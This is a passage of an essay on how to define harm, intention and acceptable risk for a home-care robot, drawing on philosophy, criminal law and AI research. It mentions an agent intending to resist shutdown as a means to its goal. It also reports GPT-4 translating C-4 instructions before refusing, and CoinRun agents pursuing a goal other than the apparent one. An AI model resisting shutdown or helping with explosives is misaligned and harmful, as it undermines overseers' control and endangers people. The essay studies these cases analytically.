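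In Beckers and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its designers have assumed that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car swerves into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more badly. They assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car, and set the default utility at 1.

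Hitting the fence scores below the default, so the first condition holds. To test the second, the investigator changes "swerve" to "do nothing" but keeps "hits the stationary car" at its actual value, no. Bob is then uninjured, so swerving rather than doing nothing caused his injury, and the car harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

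Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. That adds a third action to the model, alerting Bob. If he is right, this action would have led to no injury, so the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the disagreement, but it reduces it to whether Bob could have avoided the crash in 8 seconds, a factual question on which a court can at least hear evidence.

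The same distinction applies to the bruised forearm. If the robot could only catch the mother hard or let her fall, then, assuming the default is no injury, it harmed her under this definition but did not strictly harm her. If it could have caught her by the waist without leaving a mark, it strictly harmed her.

### When the injury was coming anyway

The simple comparison gives a strange result when something else was about to cause the same injury. Suppose the robot knocks the mother over a second before she would have tripped on the loose rug and fallen just as hard. She would have been no better off without the robot, so on the counterfactual comparative account it didn't harm her. Philosophers call cases like this *preemption*. In an example that Beckers and colleagues took from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball strikes his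 body.

The contrastive definition handles this case. The investigator keeps "slips on the rug" at its actual value, no, and removes the robot's push. The mother then stays on her feet, so the push caused the fall. The definition also improves on the tea calculation, where a cleaner jolted the hurrying robot's arm and neither the hurry nor the jolt alone made any difference. It allows a cause to have several parts, so the hurry and the jolt together harmed her, and each was part of the cause.

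Richens and colleagues get the same result for the push by measuring its *direct* harm, which leaves out its effect on whatever would have happened next. They include that effect in some cases, and use two examples to explain why. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to stop a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice can't save Bob from a captor who is about to torture him to death, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. The same equations describe both cases, yet the thief seems to have harmed Bob and Alice arguably hasn't. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the thief and total harm, which includes the torture she prevented, for Alice.

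Beckers and colleagues object that this lets modellers choose whichever measure gives the answer they want. I would want a principle for choosing, and I expect other readers would too.

Richens and colleagues say they treat Alice differently because her purpose in firing was to spare Bob the torture. Anyone using their method to apply a rule against intentional harm would therefore have to consider purpose twice, first to decide whether there was any harm and again to decide whether the robot intended it.

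Definitions that hold some facts fixed also have counterexamples. Suppose a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. An investigator using the contrastive definition may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire and then imagine a rescue. In that scenario the soldier lives, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the soldier would have died either way. Holding facts fixed lets the definition handle preemption, but it can also imply that someone did harm by not doing something that could never have worked.

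The numerical version of the contrastive definition, which Beckers and colleagues published separately, compares each outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved. If aids A and B fail independently, then in 16 of every 100 attempts the mother falls with aid A but would have stayed up with aid B. Aid A therefore does badly under this version too, with a positive harm score, although it never makes her worse off than no help at all.

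### Choosing the default

Both definitions depend on a default, and changing the default can change whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine Batman deciding to keep some golf clubs that he had thought of giving to Robin. Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is that he doesn't get them, and Batman has merely failed to benefit him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season, the default would be that he gets them, and Batman would have harmed him. They find the same pattern in tipping, where a waiter who gets no tip loses income he counts on in the United States but not in much of Europe.

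The home robot will produce many of these cases. Suppose it has helped the mother to the bathroom every night for a year, then one night it stays on its charger and she wets the bed. She is worse off than she would be with the help she has come to rely on, but no worse off than she would be without a robot. The requirement not to abandon a task partway through doesn't cover this, because the robot never started the task that night.

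Another of their examples closely resembles the bruised forearm. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. She hasn't harmed Betty if the default is drowning, but she has if the default is a rescue that leaves the arm intact and such a rescue was possible. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because reasonable people disagree about such cases, and they offer no general method for setting the default.

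A manufacturer may also be tempted to choose a default that hides harm. If the default is the company's own standard procedure, a robot that follows the procedure always has a measured harm of zero, however many people fall. Beckers and colleagues raised this objection with the example of a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient who has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues replied that a default is only a baseline and doesn't imply good behaviour, and that the baseline in this case should be no treatment. That is a fair reply, but it depends on the person who chooses the baseline wanting an honest answer.

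The medical maxim *First, do no harm* is similarly ambiguous. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that if the maxim means giving a patient the due standard of care, it can't also mean avoiding counterfactual harm. A robot, too, could do everything a careful human carer would do and still leave the mother worse off than if it had kept away.

It is probably safest to name two defaults and record a harm if the mother is worse off than she would have been under at least one of them. The first default is that the robot keeps away, which identifies the harm in the case of aid B. The second is that it gives the help its instructions promise, with ordinary care, which identifies the harm in the night on the charger. The manufacturer should publish both before anybody gets hurt, because afterwards each side will favour the default that suits it.

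### Whether to give up on the word

Bradley considered this sort of difficulty in 2012 and concluded that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" in a passage quoted by Beckers and colleagues, and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. He found two problems most serious: preemption and the difference between harming somebody and failing to benefit them. *Harm*, a later paper on the counterfactual comparative account, argues that both problems have the same source and that an attempt to defend the account against them fails.

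Other philosophers think he gave up on the concept of harm too soon. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes his remark that it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and proposes that to harm someone is to have a negative influence on her well-being. That matches how people talk, although an engineer would still have to find out what counts as an influence. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes harm from harming and holds that a person suffers harm if she loses well-being or is in a bad state. On that view the bruise is a harm in itself, whatever the robot prevented, and whether the robot *harmed* her is a separate question.

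Beckers and colleagues give the more practical answer that the law already uses the word. They counted over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and point out that a machine, unlike a person, has no informal sense of the term to rely on.

A manufacturer can accept most of Bradley's argument and still write the rule. It doesn't need a definition that works for Batman, only one that works for a robot in somebody's home, and replacing a messy word with a narrower one is more or less what he recommended. For the home robot, it might read:

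> The robot harms a person if its behaviour causes them pain, injury or damage to their physical or mental health, and they would have been better off if it had stayed away or had given the promised help with ordinary care. If the robot merely happened to prevent another injury, that does not excuse the harm.

The last sentence addresses the case of the loose rug. The phrase "merely happened to" distinguishes a robot that knocks the mother over just before she slips from one that grabs her arm because she is slipping, so even this narrow definition relies partly on the idea of purpose.

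### Protecting the owner's options instead

Lost independence still fits badly, since a person can lose it without pain, injury or illness. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that the robot instead protect a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens to her next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about within some period. If the mother can reach eight different situations in the next few minutes, such as being in the garden or at the stove, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot locks her in her chair and she can reach only one, it is log₂ 1 = 0. When results are uncertain, the measure includes only the differences that her choices reliably make.

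Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasted this bottom-up approach with top-down attempts to define how a machine should behave. The robot doesn't need to understand the English word "harm". Salge and Polani also think the measure can adapt to many situations and robot bodies.

Defining harm as a loss of empowerment gets several hard cases right. Death removes all of a person's options, and a broken hip removes many. Locking the door to keep the mother off an icy path immediately lowers her empowerment, so the robot has a reason not to lock it, whereas the First Law's inaction clause gave it a reason to do so. A robot that took over her kitchen until she could no longer manage alone would also score worse, if it calculated what she could do without its help and looked months ahead, which is far harder than looking a few minutes ahead.

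But the measure barely accounts for pain. A scald on the back of the hand or a day of insults may leave the mother able to do everything she could do before. The measure also doesn't distinguish options by how much they matter, so unlocking the cupboard where she keeps the bleach counts as giving her more options, and so does agreeing to hit the cleaner on request. It is unclear how to weigh her options against her husband's when they both want the same chair. Salge and Polani's demonstrations were proof-of-principle scenarios, very different from a robot supporting half of somebody's weight.

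So empowerment looks more useful as a second measure than as a replacement. The manufacturer could keep the definition of harm for injuries and use empowerment to detect when the robot is limiting what the mother can do, which the injury records would never show. But empowerment would measure only her loss of options, not whether the robot intended it. She loses as many options if the robot moves her walking stick to vacuum and forgets to put it back as she does if it hides the stick to keep her in her chair.

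## What counts as intentional

Whether the robot hid the walking stick or forgot to put it back depends on why it moved the stick. Criminal courts regularly decide such questions about people, and they use more than two categories. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) searched English and American criminal law for definitions that would fit a machine that has learned its own behaviour. He started from the law because he thought relying on it would protect a programmer in court better than relying on psychology or ethical theory.

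### The grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, has four grades of fault. The home robot could spill tea on the mother at any of them:

| Grade | State of mind | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acts in order to cause the result | Throws the tea at her to keep her in her chair |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of causing the result | Takes the short route past her hand, predicting that the tea will splash her |
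| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Hurries with a full cup, predicting a 1-in-20 chance of a scald |
| Negligence | Is unaware of a risk it should have been aware of | Hurries with a full cup and makes no prediction about scalds |

Strict liability is below negligence and requires proof only of the harm. A higher grade generally includes the lower ones, so the rule's author only has to choose the lowest grade to forbid. A rule that covers only purpose forbids only throwing the tea. A rule that also covers knowledge, as Elijah Baley's "to its knowledge" does, forbids the splash too. If the rule also covers recklessness, somebody must decide which risks are justified. If it covers negligence, it becomes a rule about how well the manufacturer designed the robot.

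In ordinary legal use, "intentional" covers the top two grades, which English lawyers call *direct intent* and *oblique intent*. A person can directly intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a robot that frightens the mother to keep her off an icy path has intended to frighten her.

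An intended result doesn't have to be likely either. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. English law also punishes failed attempts, even ones that could never have succeeded, such as trying to murder someone who is already dead. A rule against intentional *harm* wouldn't cover a robot that swings at the mother and misses, because it hasn't harmed her. The manufacturer should probably add attempts to the rule, since the same policy may hit her next time.

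The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows that they will. Since the 1990s case *Woollin*, English juries may infer intent from such knowledge only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

Ashton added that certainty should be judged on the assumption that the plan works. If the bomb will probably fail, the passengers' deaths are unlikely, but they are still practically certain if it explodes. Similarly, if a robot managed to squeeze between the mother's chair and the wall only one time in three, but crushed her toes whenever it got through, it would obliquely intend that harm on every attempt.

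The law also needs an exception for rescues. A father may throw his child out of a burning building, knowing the fall will cause serious injuries, because the child would otherwise die. The legal scholar J. C. Smith thought a person who acts to prevent a result doesn't also intend it obliquely. The robot that bruises the mother's forearm while catching her is in a similar position.

### Means and side effects

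Philosophers usually discuss the father's case under the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as he does not intend the death.

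The bruise from the robot's grip is a side effect, because it contributes nothing to keeping the mother upright. If the robot instead pinched her arm to make her sit down, her pain would be the means of getting her to sit. The pinch seems worse even if it hurts no more than the grip. Many people seem to share this intuition, according to studies cited in *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

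The traditional form of the doctrine excuses a harmful side effect only if the good is important enough to justify it. It therefore condemns the bomber, because insurance money can't justify killing the passengers. A robot rule limited to purpose would have no such requirement, so it would allow the robot to scald the mother every morning on its way to the kitchen, as long as the scald wasn't a means of getting there.

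### Turning intent into a calculation

Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. An agent directly intends a result of its action if:

1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or another available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause the result.

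The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls *implicit aim*, is there because courts can't observe a defendant's intentions directly. If a man points a loaded gun at somebody's head and fires, a jury can infer what he was trying to do without a confession.

But implicit aim covers too much for the home robot. Under this condition, the robot directly intends any injury it could foresee whenever a slower or gentler option exists. It even intends to bruise the mother's forearm when it catches her, because letting her fall was less likely to cause that bruise. Taken literally, the condition also means that the bomber directly intends to kill the passengers, since he could have left the bomb at home, though Ashton treats this intent as oblique.

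*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) instead defines intention by the agent's reasons. A robot *intends to influence* a variable, such as whether the mother is in her chair, if it chooses one policy over another because of the policy's effect on that variable. If that effect were guaranteed anyway, the other policy would be just as good. The robot then intends to *bring about* a particular value of the variable if that value is possible under its policy and no other possible value would be better for the robot.

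Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a problem with the last part. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and scores a point when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which scores even higher. Falling asleep is the highest-scoring outcome, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the algorithm intends it, although the algorithm can't make the user sleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce.

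Ward and colleagues kept the idea of guaranteeing an outcome but applied it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative to what it did just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have set the fire if the money had been guaranteed. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car's destruction had been guaranteed.

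The test also counts means as intended. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine. It also intends to resist being switched off if that is necessary to fetch the coffee.

The exact test compares the robot's actual policy, π, with an alternative, π̂, from a *reference set* of policies it could have followed:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them]

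E is the expected value and U is the agent's utility, which here is the robot's own score, not the mother's wellbeing. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question, and each outcome is fixed only in specified circumstances. An outcome is intended if the inequality holds and would not hold for any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances.

Y may have to include several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and reduce her taxes, and no single reason would be enough. She intends all three outcomes. Her donation also gets her the charity's newsletter, but leaving that out of Y makes no difference to the inequality, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

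### The owner in the doorway

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second it takes to reach the kitchen, and the mother is standing in the doorway. Pushing her aside and going through takes 5 seconds and bruises her. The alternative policy is to go straight through if the doorway is clear, which takes 5 seconds, and otherwise to detour through the hall, which takes 20.

Pushing scores −5. The alternative scores −20, because the mother is in the way, so the robot pushes. To find out what it intended, an investigator fixes different outcomes and recalculates the alternative's score:

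| What is guaranteed | Score of the alternative | Is it at least −5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | No |
| The doorway is clear | −5 | Yes |
| The mother has a bruise | −20 | No |
| Both | −5 | Yes |

If the doorway were guaranteed to be clear, the alternative would be as good as pushing, so the robot intended to get the mother out of the doorway. Guaranteeing the bruise doesn't make the alternative as good, because the robot would still have to take the detour. Guaranteeing both outcomes does, but only because the doorway is clear, and the test excludes any set that contains an unnecessary outcome, so the robot did not intend the bruise.

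The result depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. If the only alternative is a policy that always takes the detour, that policy scores −20 even when the doorway is clear. The robot would then have intended to arrive in 5 seconds but not to move the mother. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a finding of intent by choosing alternatives that suit it, just as it could hide harm by choosing a convenient default.

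A small change to the story makes the injury intended. Suppose the robot isn't strong enough to push the mother aside, but a painful knock on the shin makes her step back. If the pain were guaranteed whatever the robot did, she would step back, the doorway would be clear, and the alternative would score −5. The robot therefore intended to cause her pain.

### The problem of closeness

The mother is unlikely to be comforted that the robot intended only to move her. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Chyrowicz (2023) traces it in *Niebezpieczne związki* to an article by Philippa Foot on abortion and double effect. Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in the exit, who blow him up with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death.

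Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect often turns out to be an intended neutral effect followed closely by a foreseen bad one. According to *The Closeness Problem* (2021), critics of double effect think people can describe their intentions so narrowly that hardly anyone has to intend harm. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp begin *Quinn on Double Effect* with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

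Causal models have the same problem. The calculation above uses separate variables for the clear doorway and the bruise. If an engineer replaces them with one variable, "the robot shoves her hard enough to bruise her", then guaranteeing the shove also guarantees a clear doorway. The alternative then scores −5, and the bruising shove counts as intended. The robot behaves identically in both models, so the finding depends on how finely the engineer divided up the event.

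One reply is that a careful account of intention can still draw a clear line. *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills, 2007) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions are parts of plans. An intention makes an agent look for ways to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions and leads the agent to track its success, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains. The robot pushes harder if the mother doesn't move but drives on if she moves without bruising, so it intended to move her and not to bruise her. This answers critics who think there is no line, but not those who, like Foot, think such a line would wrongly count the injury as unintended.

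Warren Quinn drew the line elsewhere, between *direct* harmful agency, in which the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further its purpose, and *indirect* harmful agency, in which it doesn't. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained that direct agency "requires neither that harm itself be useful" nor an especially close causal link between the harm and whatever is useful. The robot in the doorway deliberately does something to the mother, and she gets hurt as a result, so its agency is direct. Its agency is indirect when it splashes her on the way past, because its plan doesn't involve doing anything to her.

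Some philosophers have criticised Quinn's version or tried to improve it, but an engineer could use it fairly easily by marking the variables that describe a person's body, such as contact, position and movement, then checking whether the robot intended any of them and whether the harm followed. In the doorway, if the contact is guaranteed, the mother moves and the alternative scores −5, so the robot intended the contact. The bruise followed from that contact, so distinguishing the two no longer excuses the robot.

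In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) would rely on people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a particular action, rather than on foresight or closeness. Most people would say that the robot shoved an old woman out of its way. English judges do something similar when they leave the meaning of intent to a jury's good sense. A jury can decide this after an injury, but a manufacturer needs to know beforehand which actions to exclude.

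### When the robot doesn't model the harm

Ward and colleagues also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to the agent's utility. This leaves another gap, because a robot can't intend a bruise if its model has no variable for bruises or if nothing in its score depends on them.

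This makes sense for honest mistakes. In a case philosophers often discuss, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. It would be unfair to judge him by facts he didn't know.

But a manufacturer decides what goes into a robot's model, so it could make the robot unable to intend harm by giving it no way to represent harm. It might do this by accident. In *model-free reinforcement learning*, a robot learns which actions earn the most reward without explicitly predicting what they will cause. Such a robot could learn that bumping the mother's shin clears the doorway without having any variable for pain. Ashton thinks these systems still plan implicitly, because the reward carries information about which future situations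 are desirable. But it would be hard to identify an intended injury in a system that never explicitly predicts one.

For people, the law limits this excuse with *wilful blindness*: courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids finding something out as if they knew it. For robots, the equivalent would apply to the company. If a company's own tests showed that its robot bruised people in doorways, and the company responded by removing the bruise sensor, it shouldn't be able to rely on the robot's ignorance. The manufacturer's rule about what the robot must be able to detect should also require the robot to predict injuries on a published list, including burns, falls and crushing, with a stated accuracy.

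The robot can predict the bruise without intending it. Suppose the manufacturer adds the bruise to the model and deducts 10 points for it. Pushing now scores −15, which still beats −20, so the robot pushes. If the bruise were guaranteed either way, the alternative would score −30 and the robot would still push, so it didn't intend the bruise. It now knows that pushing will cause the bruise, which it didn't know before. A rule that forbids only purposeful harm would permit the push both before and after this change, which is a strong reason to extend the rule to harm the robot knowingly causes.

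### Testing trained systems

An engineer usually can't read a learned robot's model directly, so Ward and colleagues proposed a behavioural version of their test. The investigator guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was probably part of the reason for its original behaviour.

The daughter could test whether the robot moves the walking stick to keep her mother in her chair by arranging for her mother to stay there anyway, perhaps by sitting with her for the afternoon. If the robot then leaves the stick alone, it had probably been moving it to keep her seated. If it still moves the stick and vacuums as usual, keeping her seated probably wasn't the reason.

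Ward and colleagues applied this approach to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin therefore wasn't enough of a reason for its behaviour, though it had looked like the goal throughout training. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so it did intend to get the coin.

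They also tried the approach on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Getting the user to seek help had apparently been intended.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana" but kept hinting when the user said "apple".
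- When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get "monkey" first. It had adopted an intermediate goal.

Another result was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour when the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

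This is a serious problem for testing a home robot, because guaranteeing one outcome can easily change something else. For example, the robot might leave the stick alone because the daughter's presence makes it more cautious. She would need to repeat the test in several ways, such as waiting until her mother is asleep in the chair.

Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural test agrees with the exact one if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from the alternative only when that gives it a strictly higher score. Real robots don't always adapt optimally. Checking every possible combination of outcomes is also impractical, even in a video game. The GPT-4 examples are demonstrations, so they don't show how often the test gives the wrong answer.

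*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a quantitative measure of intention instead of a yes-or-no answer. That may better suit a robot whose behavior is learned, but someone would still have to decide what number triggers the shutdown.

### Whether machines have intentions at all

All these tests assume that it makes sense to attribute intentions to a machine. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. If the law makes liability depend on intention, the people who use AI may escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI by *objective standards*, which depend on how a reasonable person would behave and not on what happened inside the machine. They see the people who design, deploy and use AI as the responsible parties.

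List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more willing to count machines as intentional agents. An intentional agent, in his sense, pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how they should become. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, List asks whether we can explain a system's behaviour well by treating it as such an agent. If we can, he takes that as evidence that it really is one.

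List argues that a robot can be described both as running an algorithm and as having intentions, because a description at one level doesn't rule out another. We can describe a person as a collection of firing neurons, but we still need to mention her intentions to explain why she voted as she did. A sceptic could object that language models give inconsistent answers and so may have no stable beliefs. List treats this as largely an empirical question and cites research that found representations of space and time inside such models.

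These positions are more compatible than they seem. Ayres and Balkin deny that machines have *human-like* intentions, while List requires only states that play the role of beliefs and goals. The robot rule requires even less, since it depends only on why the software selected an action.

Proposals from 2026 would have courts or regulators examine facts of this kind while leaving responsibility with people. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. It would use this evidence to divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

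In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which rates a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions by itself), temporal commitment (persisting over time) and coherence, then averages the five ratings. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Systems at higher levels should have more human oversight. They present the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

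The score could help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a type of robot, but it doesn't show whether the robot intended a particular injury. A robot at level 4 can still spill tea because a wheel caught on the rug. The average can also hide a lack of foresight, which matters most. A robot that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and reaches level 3, one below the top, although it can't anticipate that someone will be scalded.

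Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that designers could lower a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. This would probably be a mistake for a robot that carries boiling water, because it would lower the intentionality score by making the robot worse at predicting injuries, and that kind of ignorance already excuses too much. Limiting which tasks the robot can start by itself would be safer.

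Ayres and Balkin seem right about compensation. A scalded owner shouldn't have to prove what the robot's policy was optimising before anybody pays for her treatment. But an engineer can't work out what to repair from objective standards alone. A better camera would help if the robot knocked the mother over because it failed to detect her, but not if it knocked her over because she was in the way. The manufacturer should therefore accept liability without proof of intent, and use a test of intent to decide whether the robot has broken the rule against intentional harm.

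For the home robot, that rule might define the word as follows:

The robot harms a person intentionally if it causes harm by an action it chooses in order to harm them, or in order to touch, hold or move them while expecting this to harm them. Harm is also intentional if the robot predicts that its action is practically certain to cause it. A failed attempt to harm someone also counts.

This covers the shove in the doorway and the splash from the short route. It doesn't forbid catching the mother with ordinary care, because a resulting bruise isn't harm under the definition above. It does forbid scraping past the cleaner to catch the mother if that is practically certain to bruise the cleaner's shin. A manufacturer who finds that too strict could borrow from the doctrine of double effect and allow minor side effects when the robot is preventing a much worse injury. Even then, the robot couldn't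 deliberately push the cleaner aside.

The definition also leaves out a robot that hurries past the mother with a full cup, predicting a 1-in-20 chance of scalding her. The robot isn't trying to hurt or touch her, and is far from certain that it will.

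## How probable harm must be before the rule forbids an act

Most people would call that robot reckless, since saving a few seconds doesn't justify a 1-in-20 chance of a scald. But a robot that moves slowly may still trip and spill the tea, so the rule needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

The strictest option is an absolute prohibition, one that no benefit can override. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asked what such a prohibition implies for an act that only might break it. He found three possible answers, and all of them cause trouble:

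- **Any chance of a violation is too much.** Nearly everything the robot does has some chance of hurting somebody, so it may do nothing. Even parking on its charger might trip the cleaner.
- **Only a certain violation is forbidden.** Almost nothing is certain. Tea thrown at the mother might miss, so the robot may throw it.
- **A violation is forbidden above some probability.** The robot can then hand over tea carefully but not throw it.

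The obvious choice seems to be to forbid an act when its probability of harm reaches a set threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of permitting an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%, and adds that different prohibitions might need different thresholds.

A manufacturer that absolutely forbids only harm the robot aims at would still have to choose a probability threshold, because engineers can't be completely certain what a learned policy aims at. Huemer objected to a similar use of the doctrine of double effect on the grounds that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions. The ban would also allow a robot to hurry when hurrying might injure its owner, since the robot wouldn't be aiming at the injury.

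### Two acts that pass separately and fail together

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the best-known objection to thresholds. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a murderer to save his victims, but you are absolutely forbidden to kill someone who is endangering people by accident. You don't know whether either skier is doing it on purpose.

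Suppose the rule forbids an act when its chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and two skiers each have an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would allow you to shoot both, but you still couldn't kill them with a single bullet, because that one act has a 17% chance of killing an innocent person. It would be odd if you could shoot both skiers only by using two bullets.

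The same problem arises when the home robot carries cups on a tray. If each full cup has a 0.08% chance of scalding the mother, a 0.1% threshold permits two trips with one cup each but forbids one trip with both, although the total risk is about 0.16% either way.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defended the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than the permitted risk, so neither has a complaint. This defence works for the tray if one cup is for the mother and the other is for her husband.

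A limit on the risk to each person doesn't work if both cups are for the mother. Huemer made this objection but acknowledged that it might seem less troubling, because repeated risks to the same person are rarer than risks spread over many people, though in a home they are normal. He also objected that a limit per person ignores how many people are in danger. With a 10% limit, a soldier couldn't shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random to destroy, since each inhabitant would face a risk of only 10%.

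Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, would judge each choice separately and never add them up. He counts the single bullet as two choices, because the shooter could have spared either skier. If the only options were to shoot both or neither, it would be one choice, and the threshold would forbid it. Tarsney admits that this result is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions. He also tries to make the threshold less arbitrary by deriving it from a basic principle of rational choice. In the simplest cases, that principle forbids an act once it is at least as likely as not to break the prohibition. A more demanding principle could lower the threshold, which the hot tea case would require.

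Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proved that choosing a different number would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule permits some risky acts and forbids others, depending only on the possible outcomes of the act itself. If small risks can add up to a forbidden one, the rule will give different verdicts on the same behaviour depending on whether someone describes it as one act or several. He identified two kinds of rule that avoid this.

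One approach ranks safety above usefulness, so the robot minimises the chance of a violation and considers the tea only to break ties. It would let the mother go thirsty to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a scald. The other approach caps the value of doing good. If all the good an act could do is worth at most 1 point and a scald counts as minus 1,000, the robot will never scald her deliberately but will accept up to a 1-in-1,000 chance of scalding her by accident. The threshold then follows from these two values, though somebody still has to choose the 1,000.

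### The paralysis argument

A limit on risk must also specify whose injuries count and how indirectly the robot can cause an injury for it still to count. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, showed what can happen without such a boundary. They started from the common beliefs that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing it and the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.

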